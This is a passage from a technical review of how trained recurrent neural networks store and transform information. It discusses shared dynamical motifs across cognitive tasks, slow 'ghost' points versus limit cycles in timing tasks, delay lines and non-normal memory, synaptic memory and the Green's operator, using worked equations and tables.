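|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Every motif | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Reversal and memory of an angle | About as fast and as good |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory of an angle, but no reversal | Slow and variable |
| None | Neither | Slow or unsuccessful |

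Training first on two well-chosen tasks thus helped about as much as training first on 14. In the networks without a reversal motif, the new rule vector produced a new fixed point for the stimulus period, while the delay still used the old ring. This is good evidence that the stimulus and delay dynamics are separable, because the network replaced one and kept the other. It also shows that a rule vector can create dynamics that none of the earlier tasks had used, not just select existing ones, even when the recurrent weights are frozen.

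Leaving out each of the other tasks in turn gave similar results, and earlier training sped up the start of learning for nearly all of them. The exceptions fit the grouping of task periods, in which ReactAnti, ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample each had a period unlike any other. Networks learned the two matching tasks less well through a new rule vector than through full training, but they learned ReactAnti easily either way.

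A rule that only adds to the input may be a weak way to rearrange a network. In *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024) built a network of 100 units and a second network of 20 units that could scale the first one's recurrent weights up and down during a trial. They trained both on DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, then froze the larger network and retrained the smaller one on MemoryAnti. This reached high accuracy more consistently than retraining all the input weights of a comparison network, even though that meant retraining more weights. After the stimulus ended, activity in the larger network shrank back toward the origin instead of settling on a ring, but its direction still gave the angle, so here too the memory was held in a fading transient.

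### Sorting the motifs

With the inputs and requirements of each period known, one can sort the motifs into storage, transformation or both.

| Motif | Storage or transformation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Central point before the stimulus | Neither | Nothing has happened yet, and the rule is still on |
| Fixed points during the stimulus | Transformation | The stimulus is still on, and the state moves to the position for the right response |
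| Unstable point at the category boundary | Transformation | It turns an angle into one of two categories |
| Two category attractors | Storage | They keep one bit through the delay |
| Ring during the delay | Storage | It keeps the direction of the coming response |
| Plane of slow points in the integration tasks | Storage | It keeps an angle and a strength |
| Ring during a response from memory | Both | It still holds the angle and also produces the output |

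The rule that attractors store information and transients transform it fits only the middle of the table. The central point stores nothing, yet it attracts the state in at least some networks. In MemoryAnti, the fixed points during the stimulus are attractors that carry out the reversal. In the response period, the ring both stores information and drives the output. Eigenvalues can't distinguish these roles, because whether the ring drives the output depends on its orientation relative to the output weights.

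To compare two stimuli by strength, a network has to store the strength of the first as well as its angle. A ring can store only the angle, but a plane can store both, using direction from the centre for the angle and distance from the centre for the strength. Driscoll and colleagues found such a plane in the tasks that present both modalities and make one irrelevant. They show a shared ring for the simpler IntegrationModality tasks, although these also depend on strength. A ring is enough once the network has chosen, but before the second stimulus it would need some width to store the strength of the first.

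### Why networks share

Driscoll and colleagues also found shared motifs in networks nearly ten times larger and trained without noise, which suggests that networks don't share motifs just to save units. Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, attribute sharing to training itself. They designed sets of tasks to minimize interference from correlations between the tasks' inputs or outputs, and the networks still tended to share attractors and reuse dynamics. The networks also formed their attractors one after another during training. A task learned late can then use an existing attractor, which may require a smaller change to the weights than forming a new one.

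Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, give a more exact account of how learning one task affects another. When a network makes an error in task A, gradient descent changes the recurrent weights by an amount proportional to a r_Aᵀ, where r_A is the activity at that moment and a is the correction it calls for. In task B, where the activity is r_B, the same change in the weights adds

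a (r_A · r_B)

to the dynamics. If the two patterns of activity are at right angles, the lesson from A has no immediate effect on B. If they are similar, B receives the same correction whether it needs it or not. Tasks that benefit from the same correction help each other along, and tasks that need opposite ones do better apart.

This mechanism also limits how many kinds of change training can make, because a change in the weights affects the network only through the activity they multiply. Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 networks on MemoryPro, with starting weights ranging from very weak to strong enough to cause chaos. Training typically produced a ring across this range. Even with the strongest starting weights, the step that turns errors into changes in the dynamics had only about seven effective dimensions.

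They also trained 20 gated networks on DelayPro, DelayAnti, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti together. Unlike in the 15-task networks, the rule input ended before the stimulus, so these networks had to store the rule as well. In all 20, activity became more alike between tasks with the same response direction than between tasks that shared only the need for memory. In the run they describe, this happened after about 1,250 training steps, although a measure of how much each task's corrections helped the others was consistent with that grouping from the start. With very strong starting weights, the grouping became less predictable. Similar activity is weaker evidence of a shared attractor than a bridge of fixed points is, because two tasks can use the same directions of the state without using the same attractor.

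### MemoryPro without a ring

If training favours shared rings, finding them repeatedly does not show that the tasks need them. Qian and Pehlevan had produced three-bit memories without stable points by penalizing resemblance to an ordinary network, and they applied the same method to MemoryPro. All 40 of their ordinary networks formed a ring. The first penalized network had a line of unstable fixed points instead, and its state kept rotating through the delay. It still preserved the order of the angles, but the readout direction rotated with the activity, so one would have to know how long the delay had lasted to decode the angle. At times the readout direction overlapped with the output weights, which an ordinary network avoids until the response.

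This network was worse than the ordinary ones when the delay was short compared with the stimulus, but clearly better in the hardest trials, which had a long delay and strong noise. A second penalized network was never better than the ordinary ones. Qian and Pehlevan trained these networks on MemoryPro alone. A rotating memory might be harder to share across tasks, because every task that used it would have to read from a moving direction. A network with 14 other tasks to learn may also have less freedom to depart from the usual solution. They leave training on all 15 tasks to future work.

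## Waiting out a delay without a fixed point

A network that has to hold an angle until a go signal arrives can let its state settle at a fixed point, because the signal will set it moving again. If the network instead has to respond 75 milliseconds after a cue, with no go signal, its state can't settle during the delay, because it would stay at the fixed point and the network would never respond. The state has to keep moving, slowly enough that the response comes on time, while retaining the memory of the cue.

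### A slow passage with no fixed point

One variable is enough to build a system that waits like this. Let x change at the rate

dx/dt = x² + r

This is the simplest form of the "ghost" that Sussillo and Barak described. For any r above 0, there is no fixed point and x always rises, but it slows near 0, where its speed falls to r. x takes π/√r time units to go from far below 0 to far above it, which is 31 at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001. If x starts at 0, it takes half as long.

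Since q is half the squared speed, it equals r²/2 at the slowest point:

| r | q at x = 0 | Time to travel 1 at the slowest speed | Actual time from −0.5 to 0.5 | Full passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 27 | 31 |
| 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 310 | 314 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1,000,000 | 3,138 | 3,142 |

An analyst who used a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would accept x = 0 as a fixed point in every row, and might conclude that the system stores something by resting there. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the analyst would still accept it in the last two rows.

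The table also makes it harder to set the threshold by the length of the task. At r = 0.0001, x completes the whole passage in 314 time units, too soon for a task that lasts 1,000. At its bottleneck speed, x would need 10,000 time units to travel a distance of 1, but it speeds up as it leaves. The value of q at the slowest point therefore gives only an upper limit on how long the state stays nearby.

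Linearizing makes the bottleneck look even more like a memory. The slope of x² + r at 0 is 0, so in the linear approximation a small displacement neither grows nor decays, as on a perfect line attractor. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, show that the same holds at slow points in general. Let c again be the step left over at a slow point. The gradient of q there is (J − I)ᵀc, and it has to be zero at a minimum of q, so

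cᵀJ = cᵀ

If c is not zero, it is a left eigenvector of J with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Every slow point where a search has fully converged therefore has a mode that seems never to decay, whether or not the network uses it for memory. That mode's selection vector points along the drift, so the drift always carries the state along the mode.

Dinc and colleagues reserve the word "ghost" for slow points at which all the other modes decay, because only these reliably draw nearby states toward the slow direction. If a slow point also has growing modes, states can escape along them.

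### Timing a response

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, used a delayed activation task, in which the network starts from a given state, must keep its output at 0 for a set time, and must then switch it to 1. There is no cue to remember, so the network needs to store only how much time has passed.

They first trained 100-unit networks whose recurrent weights had rank two, which means that all feedback passes through two numbers and the dynamics fit on a plane. The delay lasted 75 milliseconds and the response period 10 milliseconds. What the network learned depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The network failed at a learning rate of 1. At 0.01, its state moved around a limit cycle, and at 0.0001 it moved slowly through a region of slow points.

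During the trial, units in both successful networks became active one after another. Afterwards, the first network kept repeating this sequence, while the second settled into constant activity.

Kurtkaya and colleagues reduce the two mechanisms to models with one adjustable number each. One is the ghost above, which starts at 0 and responds once x has escaped. The other is x(t) = sin(2πrt), which responds whenever x is negative. For a delay of 100 time units and a response period of 10, the right settings are r = 0.000247 for the ghost and r = 0.005 for the cycle:

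| Time | Required output | Ghost | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | None (trial over) | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 350 | None | 1 | 1 |

The trial ends at 110, but the outputs stay the same until 200. An experimenter who recorded only complete trials, or stopped soon after them, could not tell which mechanism produced the outputs.

As the state passes through the ghost, the distance it has covered records the elapsed time, so the transient stores the information. The same movement also produces the response, so no attractor is needed before the response is due. The limit cycle is an attractor, so it fits slightly better with the rule that attractors store information. But the loop itself does not change, and only the state's position on it indicates the time.

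### A short wait after the response

The delayed activation task does not constrain the output after the response period. Kurtkaya and colleagues added a requirement that the output return to 0 for 30 milliseconds, and compared 1,600 rank-two networks trained with and without it. Most networks trained with the requirement learned limit cycles, while those trained without it learned slow points when the delay was short and more often learned limit cycles as the delay grew.

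This is probably because a state that passes a ghost and comes to rest on the response side of the boundary never switches the output off, whereas a state on a loop crosses back on its own. A network could also produce the extra period without a loop if its state crossed the boundary twice and then came to rest, but training seems to find the loop more easily.

This matters when comparing networks with animals. In many experiments the animal is rewarded as soon as it responds, and whether it must then sit still is an incidental choice by the experimenter. In a network, that choice can determine whether an analyst finds slow points or a limit cycle, even though the network has to remember the same information either way.

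### Why long delays favour cycles

The two models also explain the effect of the learning rate. If training sets r too low in the ghost, x does not escape before the trial ends and the output stays at 0. A slightly different r would give the same output, so the gradient is zero and training stops permanently.

Suppose the delay and the response period both last T. The best value of r is π²/(4T²), and the region without a gradient begins at a quarter of that, so a downward step of 3π²/(16T²) is enough to end training. The step that training takes is the learning rate times the slope of the error, and just above the best value this slope is 2T²/π². The largest safe learning rate is therefore

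(3π²/16T²) ÷ (2T²/π²) = 3π⁴/(32T⁴)

The same calculation for the limit cycle gives a largest safe learning rate of 1/(24T²). Doubling the delay reduces this limit by a factor of 4, compared with 16 for the ghost. The two limits are equal at T ≈ 15, in units of the system's own time constant, and the cycle allows a larger learning rate than the ghost only above that value. If the response period is much shorter than the delay, the powers of T rise from 4 to 5 for the ghost and from 2 to 3 for the cycle.

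To test these predictions, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained about 80,000 networks, most of them with unrestricted recurrent weights and on a task with two cues. In this task, one of two inputs delivered a pulse, and the network had to activate the matching output after a delay. The researchers varied the delay, the learning rate and the random starting weights, and recorded which mechanism each network learned, if any.

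| Limit | Predicted power of the delay | Measured power | Effect of doubling the delay on the largest usable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-point solutions | 4 to 5 | 4.05 ± 0.10 | Falls about 17-fold |
| Limit cycles | 2 to 3 | 2.72 ± 0.07 | Falls about 7-fold |

Networks learned either slow points or limit cycles at low learning rates, only limit cycles at higher rates, and nothing at still higher rates. When the task included a 50-millisecond wait after the response, slow-point solutions disappeared. In a control task that did not require memory, the power fell to 0.38, so most of the difficulty comes from the delay rather than the length of the trial.

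The agreement is impressive for models with a single parameter, but the experiment tests what networks can learn more than how they work. An automatic index sorted the successful networks by how strongly their activity oscillated, and those that did not oscillate counted as slow-point networks. With unrestricted weights, such a network might have used some other transient, such as a delay line that passes activity from unit to unit. The limits also apply to training by gradient descent at a given step size, and do not show that a network with the right weights would have trouble using a ghost to span a long delay.

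During training, one rank-two network first formed a line of slow points, which then curved and finally became a limit cycle. The mechanism an analyst finds may therefore depend on when training stopped.

### Remembering which cue came

A network can time a delay with a single ghost, but it cannot distinguish two cues if both send its state along the same path. Dinc and colleagues followed networks as they learned to do both.

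The first network, a rank-one network trained on the delayed activation task, solved it by forming a ghost, and its number of fixed points never changed during training. With a higher learning rate, a true pair of fixed points appeared. The state then stayed on the wrong side of the boundary, and the network never responded. A stable fixed point is therefore a problem in this task, although it might work well as a memory in others.

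A rank-two network then learned, in two abrupt stages, to report which of two cues it had received 50 milliseconds earlier. First it formed two attractors, one for each response. These separated the cues, but the network responded too early because nothing slowed the state on its way to an attractor. Later it formed two ghosts, one on the way to each attractor, and began to respond on time.

Here the attractors correspond to the finished responses, and a transient holds the memory of the cue during the delay, which is almost the reverse of the usual arrangement. The attractors still contribute to the memory, because each cue puts the state in its own attractor's basin. The response is therefore determined from the start, and the ghosts only delay it.

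A network with unrestricted weights handled the two cues differently. A ghost delayed the response to one cue. After the other, the state took a long curved path through the high-dimensional state space, with no slow point to delay it. A search for slow points would have found only the memory that relied on the ghost.

The delayed match task needs more storage, because the network has to report whether two cues separated by a delay are the same. The rank-two network kept its state near ghosts on and around an oscillating path until the second cue arrived. That cue either moved the state onto a larger cycle, which produced a response, or left it on a smaller one, which did not. The network with unrestricted weights at first formed a ghost that delayed every trial in the same way. It learned to compare the cues only after adding further fixed points, and the final network used these together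 with the ghost to steer the state until the second cue came.

Dinc and colleagues describe one network of each kind in detail. Their evidence is mainly that the paths run close to the slow points and that the slow points appeared as performance improved. A stronger test would be to change the speed at one ghost and check that only the matching response shifted in time. They identify ghosts as points where, in continuous time, one eigenvalue is near zero and all the others are negative. By the equation for c, any slow point has an eigenvalue near zero, so the evidence for a funnel is that the others are negative.

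### When the delay itself carries information

Nothing so far explains why the state should move during a delay that a go signal will end. In *Low dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, a preprint first posted in 2018, Cueva, Saez and colleagues looked for such movement in recordings from monkeys performing four tasks. They trained a classifier to distinguish between the activity at two different moments of the delay. If the state is at a fixed point, the classifier can do no better than chance.

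In one task, the monkeys saw a picture and waited 1.5 seconds to find out whether they would get a reward. After about the first half second, the classifier fell to near chance in all three recorded brain areas. Other classifiers could still decode the expected reward from the same activity, so noise did not cause the drop. This pattern looks like storage at a fixed point.

In another task, the monkeys felt a vibration and had to compare its frequency with that of a second one 3 or 6 seconds later. Over any half second, the activity again seemed constant. But the classifier could distinguish moments more than a second apart, so the state was drifting. The apparent fixed points in the first task could be the same kind of drift, observed too briefly to detect.

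Cueva and colleagues then trained recurrent networks on the vibration task. A network that only had to compare the frequencies stored the first one at fixed points. When it also had to predict when the second vibration would come, its state drifted much as the monkeys' activity did. The drift came from the need to keep time rather than the need to remember a frequency. Elapsed time was also easier to decode from the monkeys' activity in the two tasks that required them to judge durations.

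Most of the information about time came from a steady rise or fall in each neuron's activity. Once Cueva and colleagues subtracted this trend, they could hardly decode time at all. The drift therefore runs roughly along a line, which lets the item and the time coexist. Take two variables that change at the rates

da/dt = 0 and db/dt = 0.01

Here a holds the item and b holds the time. The state never stops moving, but a stays exactly constant. Since q is 0.00005 everywhere on the plane, a threshold of 0.0001 would count every state as a fixed point and a threshold of 0.00001 would count none. Neither result would show that one direction stores the item perfectly while the other tracks time. A decoder trained to read a at one moment would work at any other, and in the monkeys' recordings, decoders for the item trained on one part of the delay did work on another.

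### Which networks form a smooth slow ring

If a memory only has to move slowly enough to last through a delay, it helps to know which networks learn to move slowly everywhere along a ring or line. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested divisive normalization, a mechanism common in the cortex. Each unit in their networks divides its input by a constant plus the activity of an inhibitory partner, whose activity grows with that of the network. This limits strong activity without changing its pattern much.

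The networks with division were compared with two widely used gated types, the GRU and the LSTM. In one task, the network had to keep updating an angle from a stream of turning speeds. In the gated networks, the ring of states representing the angle broke into alternating stable points and saddles, which tends to pull the angle toward a few preferred values. The networks with division had fewer stable points, more saddles and some limit cycles, and their states drifted more slowly along the ring.

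In the other task, the network had to hold an angle through a delay without input. The networks with division formed a ring on which almost every point had an eigenvalue close to 1 along the ring, and the top speed on the ring was about 0.0001 to 0.001. Ságodi and colleagues derived a bound under which a top speed of 0.001 limits the average drift to 0.1 after 100 time units. When Gu and colleagues replaced division with subtraction, networks could still hold a constant angle, but the ring broke up when changing input had to move the angle.

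Neither gated type learned the delay task, so the comparison there is one-sided. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias toward separate attractors. But Hazelden and colleagues trained gated networks to hold a direction through a delay, so the failure may be due more to the details of this training than to gating itself.

### Running on, stretching the delay and pushing the state

Kurtkaya and colleagues' networks differ most clearly after the trial ends, so the easiest way to tell them apart is to keep running them. The run has to be long enough, because in the model with a delay of 100, the cycle becomes visible only at time 200, almost a full trial after the end.

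Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* that running a network for longer, like a numerical search on q, does not fully separate fixed points from slow ones. They therefore also trained rank-one networks, whose dynamics reduce to one equation that an analyst can plot exactly. One such network, trained to add two remembered numbers, formed what looked like a line attractor from 0 to 2, but the plot showed a small, non-zero speed along it.

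If a go signal ends the delay, the experimenter can test how the memory is stored by postponing the signal. Without noise, a memory at a stable fixed point lasts indefinitely, while a memory in a ghost lasts only until the state has passed through the ghost. If the task has no go signal, the network responds at its trained time in either case, so the experimenter has to perturb the state instead.

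In the ghost with r = 0.01, a state at x = 0 takes 15.7 time units to escape. A push forward to 0.05 cuts this to 11.1, and a push back to −0.05 extends it to 20.3. At a stable fixed point, either push would fade. On a limit cycle, a push along the loop shifts the response and every later repetition by the same amount. In a network that stores a cue as well as the elapsed time, a push along the path should change when the network responds, while a push from one cue's path to the other's should change which response it gives.

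## Memory that the eigenvalues of the activity do not show

A ghost at least has an eigenvalue close to 1, which tells an analyst to expect something long-lived there. A delay line gives no such sign. In the simplest version, the first of ten units copies the input and every other unit copies the one before it:

h₁(t+1) = x(t)

hₖ(t+1) = hₖ₋₁(t), for k = 2 to 10

If the input is 0.7 at step 0 and zero afterwards, unit 1 has an activity of 0.7 at step 1, unit 2 at step 2, and so on up to unit 10 at step 10. By step 11 every unit is silent. Anyone reading all ten units can recover the 0.7 exactly for ten steps. If inputs keep arriving, the units hold the last ten inputs in order.

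The usual analysis misses this memory. With the input frozen at zero, the only fixed point is the origin, where every unit is silent. The Jacobian has ones just below its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so all ten are 0. From these eigenvalues, one would expect any disturbance to vanish after one step. A search for slow points would also miss the memory, because two units change by 0.7 each time the 0.7 moves on, which makes q equal to 0.49.

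Neither part of the rule that attractors store and transients transform holds here. The only attractor is the state with no activity, and the transient stores the inputs without transforming them. Any transformation happens in the readout. Equal output weights give the total of the last ten inputs, while weights of +1 on unit 1 and −1 on unit 2 give the change from the previous input to the latest one.

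### Why the eigenvalues miss it

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of modes at right angles to one another. In a normal linear network, any disturbance is a sum of parts along these modes, and each part shrinks or grows separately. If every eigenvalue is 0, the whole disturbance vanishes in one step. The delay line is extremely non-normal because it has only one mode, the direction of unit 10. A disturbance of unit 10 lies along that mode, so it vanishes in one step. A disturbance of unit 1 does not, so we can infer from the eigenvalue only that it must vanish eventually.

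The eigenvalues of such a network can also change a lot when its behaviour hardly changes. Adding a connection of strength 0.0001 from unit 10 back to unit 1 makes every eigenvalue satisfy λ¹⁰ = 0.0001, so each has a magnitude of about 0.4 instead of 0. But the 0.7 still travels down the line exactly as before, and only 0.00007 returns to unit 1.

A trained network can work like a line of units even if its wiring does not look like one. If ten perpendicular patterns of activity each involve every unit, recurrent weights can turn the first pattern into the second, the second into the third, and so on. The wiring diagram then shows connections everywhere, but the eigenvalues are still all 0. Goldman's *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) demonstrates this form of memory both in networks built to be feedforward and in recurrent networks that only function that way. These networks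 can be tuned to add up their inputs perfectly, as a line attractor does in the evidence tasks, although earlier work had suggested that persistent activity needs positive feedback. With the ten-unit line, an equally weighted output rises by 0.7 after the pulse and stays there for ten steps. During those steps, an experimenter could not tell from the output alone whether the network had a line attractor.

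### How much a chain can hold in noise

A memory is useful only if it can be distinguished from noise. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) measured an input's signal-to-noise ratio in the network's state k steps after it arrives, relative to the ratio on arrival. The sum of these relative values over all k is the network's total memory capacity. For linear networks with normal weight matrices, this total is exactly 1, regardless of the number of units. A longer time constant spreads the same capacity over more steps.

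A chain can do better. Let each unit multiply what it receives by a gain g, and let equal, independent noise enter every unit at every step. After k steps the signal's power has changed by a factor of g²ᵏ, and the noise that has accumulated along the way is 1 + g² + … + g²ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives these values for ten units:

| Network | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 9 | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
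| Ten separate units, each with feedback 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Chain with gain 0.5 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.000003 | 1.3 |
| Chain with gain 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.9 |
| Chain with gain 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.8 |

With a gain of 2, the signal soon grows so large that noise entering later has little effect. In slides on this work, Ganguli gives the capacity of a chain of N units as roughly constant for gains below 1, proportional to log N at a gain of 1, and proportional to N for gains above 1. No linear network can have a capacity greater than N, and Ganguli and colleagues show that any linear network that reaches this limit must contain a hidden feedforward structure that amplifies its input.

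In the chain with gain 2, the signal has grown to 512 times its original size by the tenth unit, and real units saturate long before that. With saturating units, the capacity cannot exceed √N, and reaching that limit requires spreading the signal over more units at each successive stage. But nonlinearity can also help. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (2012) reports a memory lifetime of order N/log N in a network whose nonlinear units correct errors as a sequence moves along. A nonlinear stage can push a slightly wrong value back towards the right one instead of passing on all the noise it receives, as a linear stage must. The same error correction makes point attractors good at storage, but here it acts on a state that keeps moving.

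Ritter and Chadwick (2026) asked which linear dynamics best preserve a stimulus when noise is present and high activity is penalized. As they optimized a two-unit network, it first formed an approximate line attractor, then a feedforward chain, and finally a rotation. Their larger networks passed the stimulus through a series of planes and rotated it in each one. These networks resisted noise better than pure chains and used less activity than attractor networks. By contrast, ordinary training favoured a single persistent mode in the simple linear network that Qian and Pehlevan studied. Chains and rotations therefore probably arise mainly in networks trained with substantial noise.

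### Memory in variables outside the activity

The eigenvalues of the delay line mislead even though they describe the whole state. Memory can also escape an analysis because the analyst has left part of the state out. In the brain, a connection between two neurons can change strength for a second or so after use, as calcium builds up in the sending neuron's terminal and its supply of neurotransmitter runs down. This is short-term synaptic plasticity, and two equations are enough to imitate it. Let a be a unit's activity and s the temporary extra strength of its input connection:

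a(t+1) = (1 + s(t)) x(t)

s(t+1) = 0.99 s(t) + 0.5 a(t)

An input of 1 at step 0 makes the unit active at step 1, which raises s to 0.5 at step 2. The unit then falls silent, so no decoder could find the first input in its activity. One hundred steps later, s is still 0.18, so a second input of 1 produces an activity of 1.18 instead of 1.

With zero input, the Jacobian for a alone is 0. For a and s together, the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.99, and the second corresponds to the memory. The activity alone is not a state in the sense used since the first section, because the same activity and input can lead to different next activities. The term "fixed point of the activity" therefore has no definite meaning unless we also specify what the synapses are doing.

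The same applies to an LSTM, the gated network that learned to classify reviews. It carries forward both an output vector h and a separate cell vector c:

c(t+1) = f ⊙ c(t) + i ⊙ g

h(t+1) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t+1))

Here ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The vectors f, i and o are gates with values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from h and its input. The vector g is the proposed new content. If a unit's output gate o is almost closed, its entry in h stays near zero while its entry in c can hold any number. An LSTM with 100 units therefore has a state of 200 numbers, and the search for fixed points has to vary all 200. With the gates held constant, a forget gate f of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 1,000 steps, which might not show up in a 100-by-100 Jacobian of h.

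### Silent storage and active manipulation

In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (preprint 2018, journal article 2019), Masse, Yang and colleagues trained networks with such synapses. Each network had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units. Recent activity temporarily strengthened the outgoing connections of half the units and weakened those of the other half. Training also penalized high activity.

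In the basic task, a network received motion in one of eight directions for half a second and, after a one-second delay, had to indicate whether a test motion matched the first. By the end of the delay, a decoder could read the first direction perfectly from the synapses of all 20 networks, but decoding from the activity was no better than chance in 15 of them.

To find out whether the networks held the memory in their activity or their synaptic strengths, Masse and colleagues swapped one or the other between trials just before the second motion appeared. Of the 15 silent networks, 14 performed as well as before with another trial's activity but fell to chance with another trial's synaptic strengths. Setting all activity to zero for the last tenth of a second of the delay also made little difference. These results are much stronger evidence for synaptic memory than decoding alone.

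Strictly speaking, silent storage is also a transient, because it fades as each synapse slowly returns to its resting strength. Some networks could still rely on it with a delay of 1.5 or 2 seconds, but none could at 2.5 seconds.

Other tasks required the networks to change what they had stored:

| Task | What the network had to judge | Networks whose activity lost the first direction |
|---|---|---|
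| Match | Whether the second direction is the same | 15 of 20 |
| Rotated match | Whether the second direction is 90° clockwise from the first | None |
| Late rule | Either of the above, with a cue halfway through the delay saying which | None |
| Three tests, no repeats | Whether each of three later directions matches the first | 18 of 20, by the third delay |
| Three tests, wrong answers may repeat | The same | 1 of 20 |

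The last two rows are the most informative pair. When a nonmatching direction may appear twice in a row, the network has to distinguish a repeat of that direction from a match to the first one, so it cannot store both directions in the same format. On an index where 1 means identical formats, the average was 0.92 without repeats and 0.23 with them. Masse and colleagues then silenced one group of inhibitory units for 0.2 seconds before the first test. The index rose to 0.52, and accuracy fell more than when they silenced any other group. In this task, activity during the delay helps change the format of the memory.

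The equations for the synapses suggest why a rotation cued during the delay requires activity. The rotation has to move information from one synapse to another. This cannot happen when no unit is active, because each synapse then drifts back towards its resting strength independently of the others.

Tasks that required more manipulation tended to have more information in the activity at the end of the delay, with a rank correlation of 0.79. In these networks, persistent activity was more a sign of transformation than of storage, its traditional interpretation. But the correlation doesn't show that the activity carried out every transformation. In the rotated match, the input weights rotated the direction as it arrived, yet activity still persisted through the delay. The measure of manipulation also depends on the solution each network found as well as on what the task demands, because it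 compares how units respond early in the first motion with how synapses encode that motion late in the delay. The late rule and the repeated wrong answers provide better evidence, because in those cases the need for a change arises after the first motion has ended.

### Following a disturbance through the whole trial

If eigenvalues at one state can miss a memory, one can instead follow disturbances along the path that the network actually takes. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, does this for a network trained on the 15 tasks described earlier. The Green's operator is a large table with one block for each pair of time steps. If someone slightly disturbs the state at step s, the first-order effect at a later step t is

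P(t, s) = J(t−1) J(t−2) … J(s)

times that disturbance, where each J is the Jacobian at the state the network has reached at that step. No fixed point is necessary, and the network need not slow down.

For the ten-unit delay line, J is the same at every step, so the block for a gap of n steps is Jⁿ. This block contains 10 − n ones for gaps of up to nine steps and is zero for longer gaps. The table therefore shows how long the line stores an input and which unit holds it at each step, even though all the eigenvalues of J are 0.

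For a 256-unit network and a whole trial, the table would be enormous, so Hazelden never builds it. Running the linearized network forward gives the effect of any chosen disturbance, and running it backward shows which earlier disturbances would affect a chosen later state. Summaries of such runs are enough. One of them squares and adds all the effects in each block, which gives the strength of influence from one time to another. The table below shows how that strength divides between neighbouring steps and distant ones, in a task without a delay and in one where the network has to remember an angle:

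| Share of the total response | Before training, either task | ReactPro, trained | MemoryPro, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near in time | about 0.83 | 0.660 | 0.167 |
| Long-range | about 0.0005 | 0.017 | 0.353 |

Hazelden does not specify the gap at which "long-range" begins, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute values. After training, the long-range share is about 21 times larger in MemoryPro than in ReactPro, although the same weights perform both tasks and the shares were almost equal before training. We would expect this if training had built a memory that the network uses in MemoryPro but mostly doesn't use in ReactPro.

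Hazelden also used the operator to ask which tasks share computations. The test was how well different measures of similarity recovered the motifs already known from earlier work on these tasks. A score of 1 means that every pair of conditions with a shared motif ranked above every pair without one, and 0.5 is chance:

| Measure of similarity | Score |
|---|---|
| Task variance: how much each unit varies with the stimulus | 0.941 |
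| Green's operator | 0.920 |
| Covariance of the activity | 0.852 |
| How strongly the local dynamics stretch disturbances | 0.785 |

The simpler measure, task variance, did slightly better, though it may have an advantage here because Driscoll and colleagues used the same kind of measure to group the task periods. Much of the operator's score comes from timing. The operator still scored 0.812 when Hazelden shuffled the labels only within the same kind of trial period. Its similarities also correlated with how well the tasks' training corrections agreed, but they added nothing beyond what task variance explained. There is little reason to prefer the operator for finding related tasks.

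Hazelden reports category memory as a failure case. In the two category tasks, the network can pass on disturbances with almost identical strengths, while the directions of its responses differ substantially. Comparing directions would therefore separate tasks that look the same by strength alone, even though Driscoll and colleagues found that both tasks store the category in the same two attractors.

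Discrete memories are a problem for this method more generally. The single unit from the three-bit section holds its bit indefinitely, yet at either stable point less than half a percent of a small disturbance remains after three steps, so the operator shows almost no lasting influence. The bit depends on which side of the boundary the state is on, and a first-order measure describes only disturbances too small to move the state across. A low long-range share therefore can't rule out storage. The delay line is the opposite case, because its memory appears in the operator but not in the fixed points.

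The table also covers a finite span, so a very slow ring and a perfect one produce nearly the same table over one trial. A long-lasting influence is ambiguous too, because P(t, s) gives the effect on the state regardless of how the network uses it. In MemoryPro, a disturbance during the stimulus can shift the angle on the ring through the delay and then shift the response, and the table shows this as one continuous influence. Multiplying each block by the output weights would show when that influence reaches the output. The product should be close to zero during the delay and become large once the response begins.

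## Keeping evidence across trials while acting within them

In reversal learning, a network has to act dozens of times while evidence is still coming in, whereas a network that stores an angle through a delay usually acts only after the delay. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, studied a version with two options, where the better option is rewarded 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. These probabilities swap once per block, at an unannounced trial near the middle.

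A single missed reward is weak evidence of a swap, because even the better option often fails to pay. A run of misses is much stronger:

| Misses in a row | Chance if the option is still the better one | Chance if the two have swapped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.343 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.240 | 29.6 |

A reward divides the ratio by 2.3, so it cancels one miss. A network can therefore do well by storing one number, a running balance of misses and rewards, as long as making a choice and receiving feedback do not erase it.

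### Forty networks and two monkeys

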